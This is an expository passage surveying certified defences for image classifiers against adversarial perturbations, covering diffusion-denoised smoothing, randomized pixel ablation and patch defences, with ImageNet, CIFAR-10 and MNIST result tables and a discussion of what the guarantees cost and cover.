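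In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added at a known strength. This is easier than removing a pattern chosen by an attacker, as the denoiser that Gu and Rigazio tested in 2014 had to do. If the denoiser works badly, the votes are more split and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

Salman and colleagues compared two ways of training the denoiser. One minimised the squared error in the pixels. The other, called stability training, minimised the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and the label it gives the clean image. On CIFAR-10, stability training gave higher certified accuracy than squared error. Stability training needs the classifier's gradients, so for classifiers they could only query, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers. They applied this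 method to image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% without access to the classifier's gradients. Training the classifier on noise still gave much higher certified accuracy.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and trained nothing for their ImageNet test. A diffusion model shrinks the image as it adds noise, so they scaled each noisy copy to match and chose the step t at which

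(1 − α(t)) / α(t) = σ²

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on clean images in brackets:

| L2 radius | Classifier trained on noise | Custom denoiser | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 33% (60%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 14% (38%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 6% (38%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | not reported | 29.5% (60.0%) |
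| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | not reported | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single system achieves all the results in a column. With σ = 0.25, the diffusion version certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1, it certifies some images at 3.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5.

Part of the improvement came from the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a much stronger one, which had learned from additional images and is 88.6% accurate without any defence. Their CIFAR-10 experiments include a fairer comparison, in which both networks learned from CIFAR-10 alone. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was then 55.7%, compared with 41% for the custom denoiser. Training the classifier further on denoised images raised the 55.7% to 63.8%. Other methods still did better at large radii. The best classifier in their ImageNet comparison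 had a certified accuracy of 23.4% at a radius of 3.0, ten percentage points more than the diffusion version.

### One step or many

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model for a single step, which makes it an ordinary denoiser that outputs an average. A full run produces sharper images but can add details that belong to another class.

The earlier example with clean values of −1 and +1 shows why the average is better here. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a one-step denoiser puts a clean +1 on the wrong side of 0 in 2.3% of runs, while an ideal diffusion model turns it into −1 in 3.4%. The certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 1.0 for the one-step denoiser, which is the full distance from the data point to the boundary, and 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.966) = 0.91 for the diffusion model. The diffusion model's radius is smaller because it picks a clean value at random when the noisy value is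 ambiguous.

The loss seems to come from the added randomness rather than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues tried a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise, and a CIFAR-10 classifier then labelled 53.8% of images correctly after noise of σ = 1, compared with 35.8% after a single step. But the multi-step method needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether a diffusion model has an advantage over a denoising autoencoder trained at one noise level. They trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10, removed noise of σ = 0.5 in one step, and measured a fixed classifier's accuracy on the results:

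| Noise levels in the denoiser's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 16.2% |
| 0.5 only | 60.1% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 68.1% |
| The full range of a diffusion model | 72.3% |

A denoiser trained at the wrong noise level was almost useless, as the theory of the best denoiser suggests. More surprisingly, training at other levels in addition to 0.5 improved the results at 0.5 by 8 to 12 points.

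### When a denoised image isn't a clean one

Even a good denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the output of the single step as

denoised image = clean image + σ × (actual noise − estimated noise)

The classifier learned from clean images but receives images that contain this leftover error, a mismatch known as covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions increased with σ.

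Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by training the classifier on randomly noised and then denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues train it on harder cases. They draw random noise, then use the gradient of the classification loss through the denoiser and classifier to change the noise by one small step that raises the loss. The classifier then trains on the resulting denoised image. This is adversarial training, but the attack changes the noise added by the defender instead of the input image.

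The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for three versions of the same defence:

| L2 radius | Classifier not adapted | Trained on denoised images | Trained on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

The test used only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of up to five points. The improvement appears at every radius, which makes it more credible than the result at any single radius. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, training on hard cases made no difference at a radius of 0.25 but added 3.8 to 5.8 points at radii from 0.5 to 1.0. On MNIST, the best methods without a denoiser still scored higher at a radius of 0.5, at 98.2% compared with 94.6%.

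Other researchers have tried to steer the denoising towards a better image, as some diffusion purifiers do. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that such adaptive methods are hard to analyse rigorously. It builds on recent work that lets a defence adapt to its input without losing the guarantee.

### Deleting pixels instead of adding noise

Adding Gaussian noise can give a guarantee against changes of limited L2 length. Deleting pixels at random can give one against an attacker who changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k of an image's d pixels, chosen at random, and delete the others. The base classifier labels many of these partial images, and the final label is chosen by majority vote. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had also classified images with most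 of their values missing, but without proving a guarantee.

As with dropout masks, fragments without a changed pixel are identical to clean ones, so the attacker can influence only those that contain a changed pixel. When the attacker changes ρ pixels, the share of such fragments is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k kept pixels come from the d − ρ unchanged ones. In the worst case, every affected fragment that voted for the correct label now votes for another. The label is safe if

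p − Δ > 0.5

For a 784-pixel MNIST digit with k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is 0.38, so the top label needs more than 88% of the votes. The proof holds for any new pixel values, so it covers eight dead sensor elements as well as eight pixels chosen by an attacker.

Keeping more pixels makes each fragment easier to classify but more likely to contain a changed pixel. In the four-pixel image, fragments of one pixel give Δ = 0.25 for a single changed pixel, so the top label needs more than 75% of the votes. Fragments of two pixels give Δ = 0.5, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. The MNIST results show the same compromise:

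| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | none |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 pixels |
| 70 | 98.18% | 6 pixels |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 pixels |

The median covers all test images and ranks misclassified ones below those with a certificate of zero. With 100 pixels kept, changing six pixels affects 56% of the fragments, so no image can have a certificate of six. These certificates come from 10,000 fragments per image and hold with 95% confidence, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 99.9%.

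On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 7 pixels and clean accuracy was 78.25%, compared with 93.02% for the same kind of network without the defence. On 400 ImageNet images, keeping 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels and clean accuracy of 61.00%, compared with about 76% without the defence.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST system with a method that only queries the classifier. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 9 for an undefended network and 22 for the best earlier defence. A better attack might need fewer than 31, but the proof guarantees a median of at least 8, so the true median for the ablation defence lies between 8 and 31. The test used 275 images and counted an abstention as a success for the attacker.

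### Why a deleted pixel should look deleted

Levine and Feizi encode deleted pixels differently from black ones so that the classifier can tell which pixels are missing. They store each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), which makes black (0, 1) and white (1, 0), and they store a deleted pixel as (0, 0). Setting deleted pixels to the average grey worked nearly as well, because few MNIST pixels have exactly that shade. The median MNIST certificate was 7 pixels with this method, compared with 8 for the pair encoding.

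Replacing pixels with random values works much less well than deleting them. When Lee and colleagues tried it in 2019, their median certificate covered changes to 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where they counted each colour value as a separate pixel. Their classifier had to distinguish real values from random ones as well as recognise the image. Levine and Feizi calculated that, if all images were equally likely, marking pixels as deleted would preserve more than twice as much information about an ImageNet-sized image as replacing them with random values.

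### Tighter counting and patch attacks

Levine and Feizi assume that every affected vote goes against the correct label, which is often too pessimistic. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) derived a stronger guarantee in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* and extended it to systems that return several labels. The correct label provably stayed among the top three for 69.2% of ImageNet photographs when an attacker could change any 5 pixels.

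Methods other than randomised ablation can also provide certificates for a few changed pixels. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) introduces a classifier called Box-NN and reports better certificates at most radii on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Researchers have also applied deletion to other kinds of data. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes one version that deletes points from three-dimensional scans and another that deletes elements of a sequence, which gives a guarantee against insertions and deletions in text.

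A patch attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change one connected region of an image by any amount. Fragments of randomly scattered pixels are a poor defence against it because most of them would include part of the patch. A 5 by 5 patch covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and about 85% of random 75-pixel fragments would contain at least one of those 25.

Levine and Feizi's later paper, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), uses the fact that the changed pixels are next to each other. The classifier votes on connected pieces of the image instead of scattered pixels. Suppose each piece is a vertical band four columns wide, and a band that runs off one edge continues at the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 such bands of 128 pixels each, and a patch five columns wide touches only 8 of them. The attacker can move at most 8 votes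 from the correct label to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe.

Because there are so few bands, the defender can classify all of them instead of a random sample. The certificate then holds with certainty rather than with 95% or 99.9% confidence. Against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the method achieved about 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy. The previous certified method achieved at most 30.3% certified accuracy and 47.8% clean accuracy.

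Classifying every piece of a large photograph still takes a lot of computation. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reduces this computation by using vision transformers, which can skip the deleted parts of the image. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this also improved certified accuracy without substantially reducing accuracy on clean images. Some faster defences give less dependable guarantees. According to the 2021 paper, one of them, PatchGuard, loses its protection when the patch is even slightly larger than the defender planned for.

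### What a certificate costs and covers

The certified radii are small for images with many pixels. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step. A change within the common L-infinity budget of 4/255 can have an L2 length of up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet tables. Raising every value by 0.01, which few people would notice, is a change of length 3.9. The certificate doesn't cover changes outside the radius, though they don't necessarily cause errors.

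Protection against one kind of perturbation may not carry over to another. In Levine and Feizi's MNIST comparison, changing a median of 4 pixels was enough to fool the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes, compared with 9 for an undefended network. Likewise, a certificate for changes to eight pixels gives no guarantee against a faint change to all 784.

Certification also takes far more computation than ordinary classification. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics processor. At 100,000 copies per image, certifying one image takes about two minutes, and the test set of 10,000 images takes two weeks. A defender who only needs labels can use fewer copies, but then gets a smaller radius for each input, or no useful radius at all.

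Clean accuracy falls as the noise increases. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier is 88.6% accurate without smoothing, 82.8% with smoothing at σ = 0.25, and 60.0% at σ = 1. A certificate also doesn't prove that a label is correct. A wrong label can receive a large and stable vote, so certified accuracy counts only images that the system classifies correctly.

### Why an adaptive attack can't overturn the proof

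Many heuristic defences relied on the attacker not knowing something, such as the denoiser's weights or the next random mask. The proofs for smoothing hold even if the attacker knows the classifier, the denoiser, the noise level and the voting rule. An attacker can average the gradient over many noisy copies, as expectation over transformation does, to find the direction in which the vote falls fastest. But by the formula, Φ⁻¹(p) can drop by at most r/σ when the image moves a distance r in any direction.

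The noise must be unpredictable. An attacker who knew the random numbers in advance could search for a change that makes the classifier fail on those particular copies, and the confidence statement would no longer apply. The patch defence that classifies every band doesn't have this weakness, because it uses no random numbers.

DiffPure's measured accuracy fell sharply when Lee and Kim attacked it with better gradients, whereas a proved accuracy holds against every attack within the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so a majority vote over many DiffPure runs would have a certified radius too, but the proof guarantees much less robustness than DiffPure appeared to have under the early attacks.

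The L-infinity budget in Lee and Kim's test, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, allows changes with an L2 length of at most 1.74. At an L2 radius of 1.75, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 32.0% of images, with a clean accuracy of 60.0%. No attack within the L-infinity budget can therefore push accuracy on the images they tested below 32.0%, apart from a small chance of sampling error. As a rough comparison, DiffPure scored higher in Lee and Kim's test, at 46.84%, but a stronger attack could still lower that figure.
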